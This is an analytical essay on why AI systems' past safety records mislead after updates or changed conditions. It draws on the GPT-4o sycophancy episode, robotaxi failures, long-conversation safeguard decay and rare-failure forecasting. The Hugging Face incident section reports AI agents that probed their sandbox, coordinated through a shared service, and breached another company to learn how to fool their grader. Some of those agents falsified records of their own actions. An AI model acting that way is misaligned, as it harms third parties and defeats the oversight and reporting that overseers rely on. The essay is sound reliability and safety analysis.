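Giving a model a new tool can make an old error rate misleading even if the rate stays the same. Suppose a shop's chatbot misstates the refund rules in one conversation in 1,000. While the chatbot can only give advice, staff catch the mistake before issuing a refund. If the shop then lets the chatbot issue refunds itself, the same mistake costs money every time. The earlier record accurately measured how often the chatbot was wrong, but not what its mistakes would cost without staff to catch them.

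A chatbot that forgets everything after each conversation can't carry a misunderstanding from one conversation to the next. If a new version adds memory, a misunderstanding may last for months, and a thousand conversations with the same person may all contain the same mistake, so they can't be counted as separate trials. Even a long record from the earlier version contains no failures of this kind, because they weren't possible without memory.

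Changing a safeguard can reveal how much of a good record was due to the safeguard rather than the model. Take the earlier example of a model that wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000 and a filter that misses one in twenty of those answers. Together they let through one dangerous request in 20,000. If the company replaces the filter with a faster one that misses half of those answers, one request in 2,000 gets through, ten times as many, although the model is the same.

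Standing instructions are the text a company puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. They are the easiest part of the system to change because they require no retraining. A company can replace them for every user in one evening, which makes them useful in an emergency.

A system's operating record can also go out of date while the system stays the same. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. If a model was harmless when people mostly asked it to write emails, that is weak evidence that it will be harmless when they ask whether to end their marriage.

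### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one of these updates in unusual detail. It released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

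To make such an update, OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text. It trains this model further on examples of good answers, then has it write its own and scores them. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. Developers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate the result.

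The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new feedback signal probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Memory also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

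As an invented example, suppose a user presents a bad business plan, and the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one. Three changes each add 1.2 points to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer still leads by 1.8 points with any one change and by 0.6 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and training starts to favour it. A developer who tested each change separately would have had no reason to reject any of them.

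Unlike MCAS, the combined model was tested as a whole. OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users it gave the model to seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems.

OpenAI's expert testers came closer to finding the fault. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style, but none specifically reported sycophancy. The company chose to trust good results from tests and users over these vague impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

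By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, four days after the release, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Boeing could not have done anything similar with the MAX, because an airline can't convert its aircraft back to the previous model in a few days.

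OpenAI's explanation may be incomplete. The company said only that each change "may have played a part", and its account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The new feedback signal might have caused most of the problem by itself. The episode also differs from the rare combinations that take millions of sessions to appear. The flattery was common from the first day and people noticed it within a weekend, but the tests missed it because they didn't measure it.

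OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would hold back a model over behavioural problems, even when other results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes are recursive practice in Downer's sense, and a sycophancy test should still be useful when OpenAI replaces the model. But OpenAI won't know how the next model will behave until somebody runs the test on it.

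### How much an old record is worth

Industrial safety standards let manufacturers argue that a system is "proven in use", but they don't specify how much the old evidence should count after the system changes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) warns in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that this can lead to overoptimistic claims. Assessors often either count the whole record or discard it. Several statisticians have tried to justify a position between these extremes, using the conservative Bayesian method that Zhao and colleagues applied to road testing.

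Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider a new version that an assessor believes is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version is known to fail once in 1,000 uses, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse. In the least favourable case, its expected failure rate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

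or about 10 percent. The new version could be a hundred times less reliable than the old one because the assessor hasn't said how bad it might be in the remaining 10 percent of cases. The method therefore assumes that it would fail every time.

A few tests are enough to rule out a version that bad. In a similar example, the assessor also has a 1 percent doubt about the old version's failure rate, so the expected failure rate of the new one starts at 11 percent. It falls to about 0.5 percent after 10 tests without a failure and to about 0.1 percent after 1,000, then stops falling. The assessor has said only that the new version is no worse than the old one, so the method assumes that it is no better either, however many tests it passes.

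The assessor can get past this limit by assuming more about how reliable the old version might have been, for example by giving some probability to its having had no faults at all. That may be reasonable for a small program that shuts down a reactor, but it makes no sense for a language model that is known to make mistakes.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that reusing the old version's probabilities as a starting point can be far too optimistic, even when an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, because an improved version may have faults that are harder to find. The mistake is easy to make because reusing the old probabilities seems cautious.

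Suppose the old version was equally likely to be excellent, failing once in a million uses, or poor, failing once in 100. If the assessor assumes the same of the new version, 1,000 tests without a failure almost rule out the poor case, because a system that fails once in 100 uses would hardly ever pass them all. The expected failure rate falls to about one in 700,000. But suppose the developers had fixed most of the faults in the poor case, so that it would now fail only once in 1,000 uses. The new version is then better than the old one in the poor case and the same in the excellent case. Yet a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so passing them is much weaker evidence against the poor case, and the expected failure rate falls only to about one in 3,700.

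The benefit of the old version's record depends heavily on how sure the assessor is that the change did no harm, and in some cases using the record saves no testing at all. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, an assessor who is 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old needs 100,000 uses without a failure to support a claim that the ordinary zero-failure bound would support at 99 percent confidence after about 40,000. In another, an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs 100,000 for a claim that would otherwise require 175,000. These comparisons are rough because the Bayesian method, which uses the old record, gives an expected failure rate, while the ordinary bound gives an upper limit.

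Littlewood and colleagues suggest some reasons for confidence in a new version. If developers have only added a check that catches certain errors, the new version is probably safer, although the check itself could cause problems. If they have fixed a bug, they are more likely to have improved the program than to have made it worse. The group knew of no case in which anyone had quantified such a belief. For a retrained language model, a high probability would be hard to justify. OpenAI had good reason to think that each change in its April update was an improvement, but the resulting model was worse in one important respect.

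The same mathematics applies when the operating conditions change but the system does not. The assessor then needs to believe that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. Littlewood and colleagues mention the software that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4 as a case where that belief was wrong.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has operated in winter and will now be used in summer. Difficult conditions, such as rain or poor visibility in heavy traffic, make up 14 percent of the winter situations and 9 percent of the summer ones. On that basis, an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor also starts with 80 percent confidence that the car fails in no more than one situation in 10,000 in either season.

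The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer situations. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident of this. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises that to about 89.9 percent, so they count for about as much as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is easier.

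This is a modest benefit in a favourable case, where the car and the roads are the same and weather records can show how the seasons differ. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the car, such as software updates, for later work. The discount would also change with different starting beliefs, so 88 percent is not a general rule.

*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) finds that evidence from before a change can add substantially to confidence in the changed system while there is still little evidence from after it. How much it adds depends on the strength of the analysis showing that the change did no harm. An AI company that releases a new version every few months nearly always has little evidence about its current version, so it has the most to gain from such an analysis, but it is poorly placed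 to produce one.

Experience is also harder to use when the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log doesn't distinguish between these failures, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the data cautiously. This is an even bigger problem after an update. If the update affects only how the monitor recognises danger, the assessor needs to know which of the old failures were missed dangers.

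### What does carry over

Some experience does carry over, because a new AI model is rarely new in every respect. Companies reuse much of their training data and many of their methods, and often the same filters and surrounding software. Sycophancy was a known problem in AI models before GPT-4o. OpenAI was also already tracking false statements and deception from one model to the next, though mainly to measure progress rather than to block a release.

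The overlap between different models' mistakes suggests that some experience does carry over. Wan and Wang could find most of one model's weak points from other models' failures, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found shared errors even between models from rival companies. Successive models from the same company probably share many errors too, though neither study tested this by following a single product through its updates.

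The same general kind of failure often recurs in a different form. Metal fatigue caused both the Comet crashes and the Aloha accident, but a test that protected against sharp window corners did not help with badly glued joints. Flattery in AI models seems to be similar. It was a familiar kind of failure in April 2025, but it had a new cause in the mixture of training signals, and it mattered more because people had begun to ask models for personal advice. Other failures arise from new abilities, such as calling the wrong person once a model can make phone calls, so earlier versions provide no record of how often they happen.

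Past failures are therefore a better guide to later versions than past successes. When one version fails in a certain way, developers have a reason to test every later version for the same failure, and the test is easy to repeat. But they can't assume the next version will avoid a failure just because the last one did. An update could remove most of the statistical value of a trillion old conversations, and the company would still have a long list of failures to check for.

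The developer of a popular AI system also relies less on the previous version's record than an aircraft manufacturer does, at least for frequent failures. At ChatGPT's volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen thousands of times on the first day after an update. If users report even a small share, the company will soon know about the problem. Boeing would need years to gather that much evidence about a new aircraft.

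Heavy use can't make up for a short time in service when failures develop slowly, as when people gradually stop checking a model's work. An earlier version's record would be most valuable for these failures, but companies retire each model too soon to build up much of one, and users may have been through several updates by the time such a failure becomes apparent.

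## What AI systems have revealed in use so far

Despite their short time in service, several AI systems have already failed through a combination of conditions, and companies or officials have described a few of these cases in enough detail to reconstruct them. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into another company's computers during a test. The test was also a period of heavy use, with tens of thousands of agents running for days on a real company network, and it exposed faults in the surrounding systems that nobody had set out to test.

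### The Hugging Face incident

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each, an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They saw some internal data and copied four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

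Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, sent three people to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. Both this estimate and the 22 percent figure can be right, since an agent may get the flag some other way.

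About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it rarely gave up on a task. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox.

All these agents could reach one internal service, which supplied them with software packages. The service had internet access so it could fetch the packages, and agents could write to it as well as read from it. They began to use it as a message board.

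OpenAI had also switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. In later experiments, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task.

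OpenAI had examined most of these pieces separately. According to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had tested and validated the sandbox, trained models to cooperate through an official tool, and studied for a decade how models cheat on tests. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a test of a persistent model that had an impossible task, thousands of other models running alongside it, and a place to leave them messages.

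The conditions reinforced one another. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and persistent ones kept looking until they found the shared service. Once one agent had left a message there, the others no longer had to find a way out by themselves. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

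Each agent was supposed to be an independent trial. Suppose one agent in 1,000 can find a way out alone. Among 20,000 isolated agents, about 20 will get out. If those 20 can post instructions, the total number that get out depends mostly on how many others read them.

The agents' mistaken belief about how they would be graded was another condition that would have been very hard to foresee. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's grader did not do. Their attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation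 that they were searching for answers.

### The warning signs

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file. This is the first known request from one agent to another, and clearer examples came later.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July outage were still unaware of the board's significance |
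| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents' traffic crashed the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, fixed a flaw and rebuilt it, which erased the board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new board | None until 19 July |
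| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

By 19 July, agents were also attacking OpenAI's own research network, and this activity, not the Hugging Face breach, set off the alert that day. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

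The combination of conditions behind the agents' behaviour was probably not rare, although OpenAI's technical report attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Unlike the conditions in the shop chatbot example, the impossible tasks, the persistent model, the shared service and the missing safeguards were all part of the set-up, so they coincided every time the test ran. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, agents had a new message board and internet access within about a day.

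Some people had more reason than others to expect the combination. One team had seen the message board in May, and the staff on call on 27 June knew that ExploitGym agents were using it. The leaders who dealt with the outage knew about a flaw in the service, so they fixed it and restarted the tests. A near miss at another plant had also preceded the accident at Three Mile Island.

OpenAI estimates that the monitors it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after learning what to look for. An earlier page might not have prevented the breach, because the people who received an alarm on 27 June correctly identified its source and still let the test continue.

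Some OpenAI employees had worried about the general risk. On 1 July, the engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models might try to take control of a machine in an "overzealous" effort to help, as The Stack reported. The company had worked hard to strengthen the sandbox, but the weak point was the service connected to it. The steel plate around the Comet's engines was likewise a sensible precaution in the wrong place. The New York Times later reported a more direct warning, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Months before the incident, two employees had written to executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time.

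### A new kind of failure or an ordinary one

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking other systems without authorisation. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers see it as the first real case of a long-feared loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one.

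Many security engineers see a familiar design mistake. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that the industry has had trouble with sandboxes for over 30 years and now assumes that something will eventually break out of them. OpenAI still let every agent write to a service connected to the internet. The first message board didn't require a hack, because OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for installing software. Heidy Khlaaf, who once audited safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents never needed access to the service, because they could have asked a person or another program to put the packages somewhere the agents had read-only access.

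The engineers are right about the way out. Anyone who had diagrammed what each agent could reach would have seen, without knowing anything about AI, that they could all reach the same service. Keirstead's remedy would also have blocked the message board, even if no one had predicted that agents would create one.

Their argument explains less of what happened on the board, where agents behaved in ways no one could have predicted from a diagram of the network. Agents with unrelated tasks divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part in it. Some refused, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another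 hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

In Downer's terms, the events of May could count as an epistemic accident, because OpenAI had reason to believe that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately, and the belief was wrong. The description doesn't fit the events of July, because by then people inside the company had seen that the belief was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, rejects the idea that the problem is mostly prosaic and complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. The second point matters more for judging what could have been foreseen, because without knowing why the on-call staff let the test continue, outsiders can't tell whether the staff misunderstood the alert or had seen many like it.

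By November, OpenAI had isolated its tests more strictly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, it had also concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and had extended its monitoring to all internal uses in which models have tools.

The independent investigation cannot establish how much OpenAI should have foreseen. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of this material, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained short passages in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions.

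OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the message boards in training, the quality of the safeguards and the company's own response. OpenAI could also redact their report, though the investigators say they noted any important redactions. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but OpenAI is still the main source on the warnings it missed.

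### A robotaxi that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

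Pulling over was a safety feature, meant to keep a car from blocking traffic after a minor collision. In its recall notice to the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and so moved the car when it should have stayed still. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had also lost track of the woman, even though her legs were visible to one of the cameras. In Exponent's view, an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and not driven on without checking.

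Cruise estimated that a crash of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such crash by then was between 5 and 39 percent. The company could easily have driven twice as far without learning of the fault.

No earlier case is publicly known in which another car threw a pedestrian under a driverless car, and it would have been hard for engineers to anticipate one. But they could have identified the dangerous state without foreseeing how the car would get into it. After any collision, a car may be unable to locate the person it hit, and moving is then a bad default whatever caused the crash. Cruise later changed the software in all 950 of its cars.

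Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning, but regulators found out later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had at first shown it the video only up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A year later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash.

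### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at some of the junctions and added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and it reported three days later that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm its decision. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked well in smaller outages. This time the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and they waited in the road for a response.

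A fairly small increase in demand can make a harmless queue like this too slow to be useful. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team can answer 600 requests an hour and normally gets 200, so hardly any car waits. If a blackout raises the number to 900, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a car that requests help will wait an hour for it. Tests with one car at one dark junction would never show this delay, and a small outage might not either.

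Waymo's strong safety record on ordinary streets was therefore a poor guide to how the fleet would behave that evening. The remote check was a backup for each car separately, but the blackout led to a common-cause failure by making all the cars need it at once. There had been an earlier sign of this problem in August 2023, when several Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco and the company blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network that connected them to its staff. An engineer who knew about that incident could have asked what else might make every car need help at once, and a city-wide power cut is an obvious answer.

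The problem was obvious immediately because the cars were stopped in the street. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks. That removes a bottleneck, but also some of the human confirmation that the company had once thought prudent.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long time, it might give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI published this on the day the parents of a 16-year-old who had died that April sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

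Both conditions, a vulnerable user and a very long conversation, were familiar. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. At about the same time, Microsoft found that its Bing chatbot could misbehave in sessions of 15 or more questions, and it temporarily limited sessions to five. That was a different kind of misbehaviour, but it was a public warning, two and a half years before OpenAI's statement, that a model's conduct early in a conversation is weak evidence of its conduct much later.

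Longer conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply had a fixed one in 10,000 chance of breaking the rules, a conversation with 10 replies would contain a bad one about 0.1 percent of the time, and a conversation with 500 replies about 5 percent of the time. In its statement, OpenAI described a worse problem, in which the chance per reply also rises. To tell the two apart, a tester has to compare late replies with early ones in many conversations hundreds of messages long.

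At ChatGPT's scale, the combination of possible suicidal intent and very long conversations can't have been rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Even if only one in 100 of them talked to ChatGPT at great length, that would be 12,000 people a week.

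The failure went unnoticed for so long because it happened in private and the person best placed to notice it was often in no state to report it. OpenAI later reported that a newer model stayed more than 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations. The company chose those conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in them doesn't show how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use.

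### What so few cases can show

How quickly people noticed these failures had little to do with how often they happened. A fleet of stalled taxis was obvious within hours, although a blackout of that size is unusual. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered so many users that the problem was obvious within a weekend. OpenAI took eight days to find agents that had been breaking into another company. The public took years to notice the weakening of safeguards, which may have been the most common failure.

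In three of the four cases in this section, an earlier event had shown a large part of what later went wrong. If these cases were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such failures with a precursor would be about 19 to 99 percent, which rules out very little. The sample is also far from random, because investigators look for warnings after a serious failure and can usually find an earlier event that resembles it. Nobody searches as hard for warnings in periods without a serious failure.

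The sample probably also overrepresents combinations of failures, because simple failures, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, don't get long technical reports. The NIST counts, in which one or two factors caused most software failures, came from large sets of ordinary bug reports, and no comparable public set exists for AI agents.

Companies also decide much of what outsiders learn. Cruise withheld the most important fact about its crash, while OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident although no law required it to. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that OpenAI then searched its past records and by late September had notified dozens of outside organisations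 of misconduct by its models, with the review still under way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the July intrusion at Hugging Face as the most severe case found so far. The number of known incidents rose steeply that summer, partly because people had started looking for them.

A single well-documented case can still disprove a general claim. In the summer of 2026, thousands of isolated agents organised themselves without instructions, which an engineer could previously have argued would never happen. One case is not enough to judge the people involved, however, and OpenAI has not published how many alerts like the one on 27 June its staff received. If they had dismissed hundreds and been right every other time, letting the test continue was a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but if this was one of three such alerts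 that year, continuing was a serious mistake.

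## How far tests, forecasts and hazard analysis can replace experience

Cruise, Waymo and OpenAI had all tested their systems before the failures described above. A test can reveal a failure only if it resembles real use in the ways that matter, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. Philosophers sometimes call this the problem of relevance, and it underlies Downer's doubts about certifying airliners by testing.

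Aircraft engines have to survive collisions with birds, so testers run an engine at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts have long argued about which kinds of bird to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Each choice makes the test more like some real collisions and less like others. A flock can also hit several engines at once, as geese did on the US Airways airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009. Testers could keep adding conditions, such as a worn engine or heavy rain, but they would never know whether the list was complete.

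An important difference between a test and real use may look harmless beforehand. The Comet's engineers, for example, saw no harm in testing a cabin that had earlier been overpressurized. Testers often know about this weakness. According to Downer, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that engineers who tested American ballistic missiles privately doubted how much the tests showed about real use.

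Some historians of engineering argue that the problem matters little in practice, because engineers want things that work and, in Edward Constant's words, "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees, except about claims of extreme reliability. Suppose a test represents every flight except one unusual kind that makes up one flight in 100,000. The test can still support a claim of one failure in 1,000 flights, but not one in a billion, because the unusual flights alone could cause 10,000 times that many failures.

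The questions in a test of an AI model may differ from the ones people will ask. The test may also have too few questions, a problem that statistical methods can partly remedy.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A thousand test questions may produce no dangerous answer even though a billion would produce many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how a model would behave across the larger number of questions from how close it came to failing on the smaller number. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

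A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that it refuses today might get a dangerous answer one time in 10,000. An ordinary test records the refusal as a pass. Jones and colleagues instead measure p, the probability that a given question produces the bad behaviour, either by asking it many times or by calculating p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. This shows which of the questions that passed are more likely to produce the bad behaviour.

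Most of these probabilities are tiny, so the next step is to convert each one to a score on a more convenient scale:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Riskier questions always get higher scores. With natural logarithms, a p of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in 100 gives −1.53, and 50 percent gives 0.37.

The survival function S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 questions, roughly one question in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, two in 1,000 score as high as the next, and so on down the list. When Jones and colleagues plotted log S against the score, the points for the riskiest questions often lay close to a straight line:

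log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer questions reach higher scores. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores and extended to scores that no test question reached.

Let Q be the score that one question in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Because log(1/n) is the same as −log n, this rearranges to

Q = −(log n + b) / a

and p = exp(−exp(−Q)) turns the score back into a probability. The published paper has a sign slip in the rearrangement, with log n − b in place of log n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a follow-up study, give it correctly.

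As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the fitted line implies that one question in 100 has a p of at least one in 100,000, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Then a is −10.32 and b is −29.82. For a service that will receive 100,000 questions, log n is 11.51, so Q is −1.774 and p is about one in 360, which means the riskiest of those questions should get a bad answer about once in every 360 attempts. The misprinted formula would give 98 percent. Forecasts made with it would have been wildly wrong, so the misprint almost certainly didn't affect the published ones.

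The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by the same factor, 0.8 in this example. The riskiest question among a million would have a p of about one in 110, and the riskiest among a billion about one in 11.

The straight line has some theoretical support. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of a large number of random values follows one of only three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that pattern in language models, but their case depends mainly on how well the line fits the data.

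They can also use the same line to forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in a given number of questions, which can be high even if no single question is very risky. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63 percent.

### How good the forecasts are

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then measured how likely four Claude models were to respond to each question with a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 questions, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

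Across all the sizes tested, some starting from only 100 questions, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Forecasts from a simpler method, which assumes the scores follow a bell curve, were too low 72 percent of the time.

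A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for everything harmful that a model might write. In a smaller experiment with more realistic measurements, Jones and colleagues asked each question at least 100 times and counted any answer that contained the key information. They looked at cases where no test question produced that information more than half the time but some later question did. The forecasts had predicted this in 75 percent of those cases, which would make them a useful but incomplete warning system.

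Asking every question so many times takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a way to estimate the chance of a harmful answer with less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its own estimates for individual rare events could make the forecasts more precise.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. Going from 1,000 test questions to the 3 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in 2025 would be a three-millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking this would take billions of questions.

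The method also works only for behaviour that someone has named beforehand. It can forecast how often a model will explain how to make a certain poison, but not a kind of failure that nobody has thought to measure. The Good-Turing estimate does give the share of failures that will be unfamiliar, but it gives no idea of what they will be.

### When the test questions come from a different world

The most important assumption is that the test questions are drawn at random from the same distribution as the later ones, which excludes new conditions. If a shop draws its test from last month's conversations and its payment system breaks down for the first time this month, the line contains no information about the breakdown. The same is true if the chatbot gets a new tool or attackers change their approach. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, but they hope that past questions will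 be representative of future ones for many kinds of risk.

The assumption can fail in effect even when nothing changes, because a small sample may not contain a rare kind of question. Suppose the model handles one question in 100,000 very badly. A test of 1,000 questions has only a 1 percent chance of including such a question, while a million uses will include about ten. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary questions, and the line drawn through them gives no information about the rare ones.

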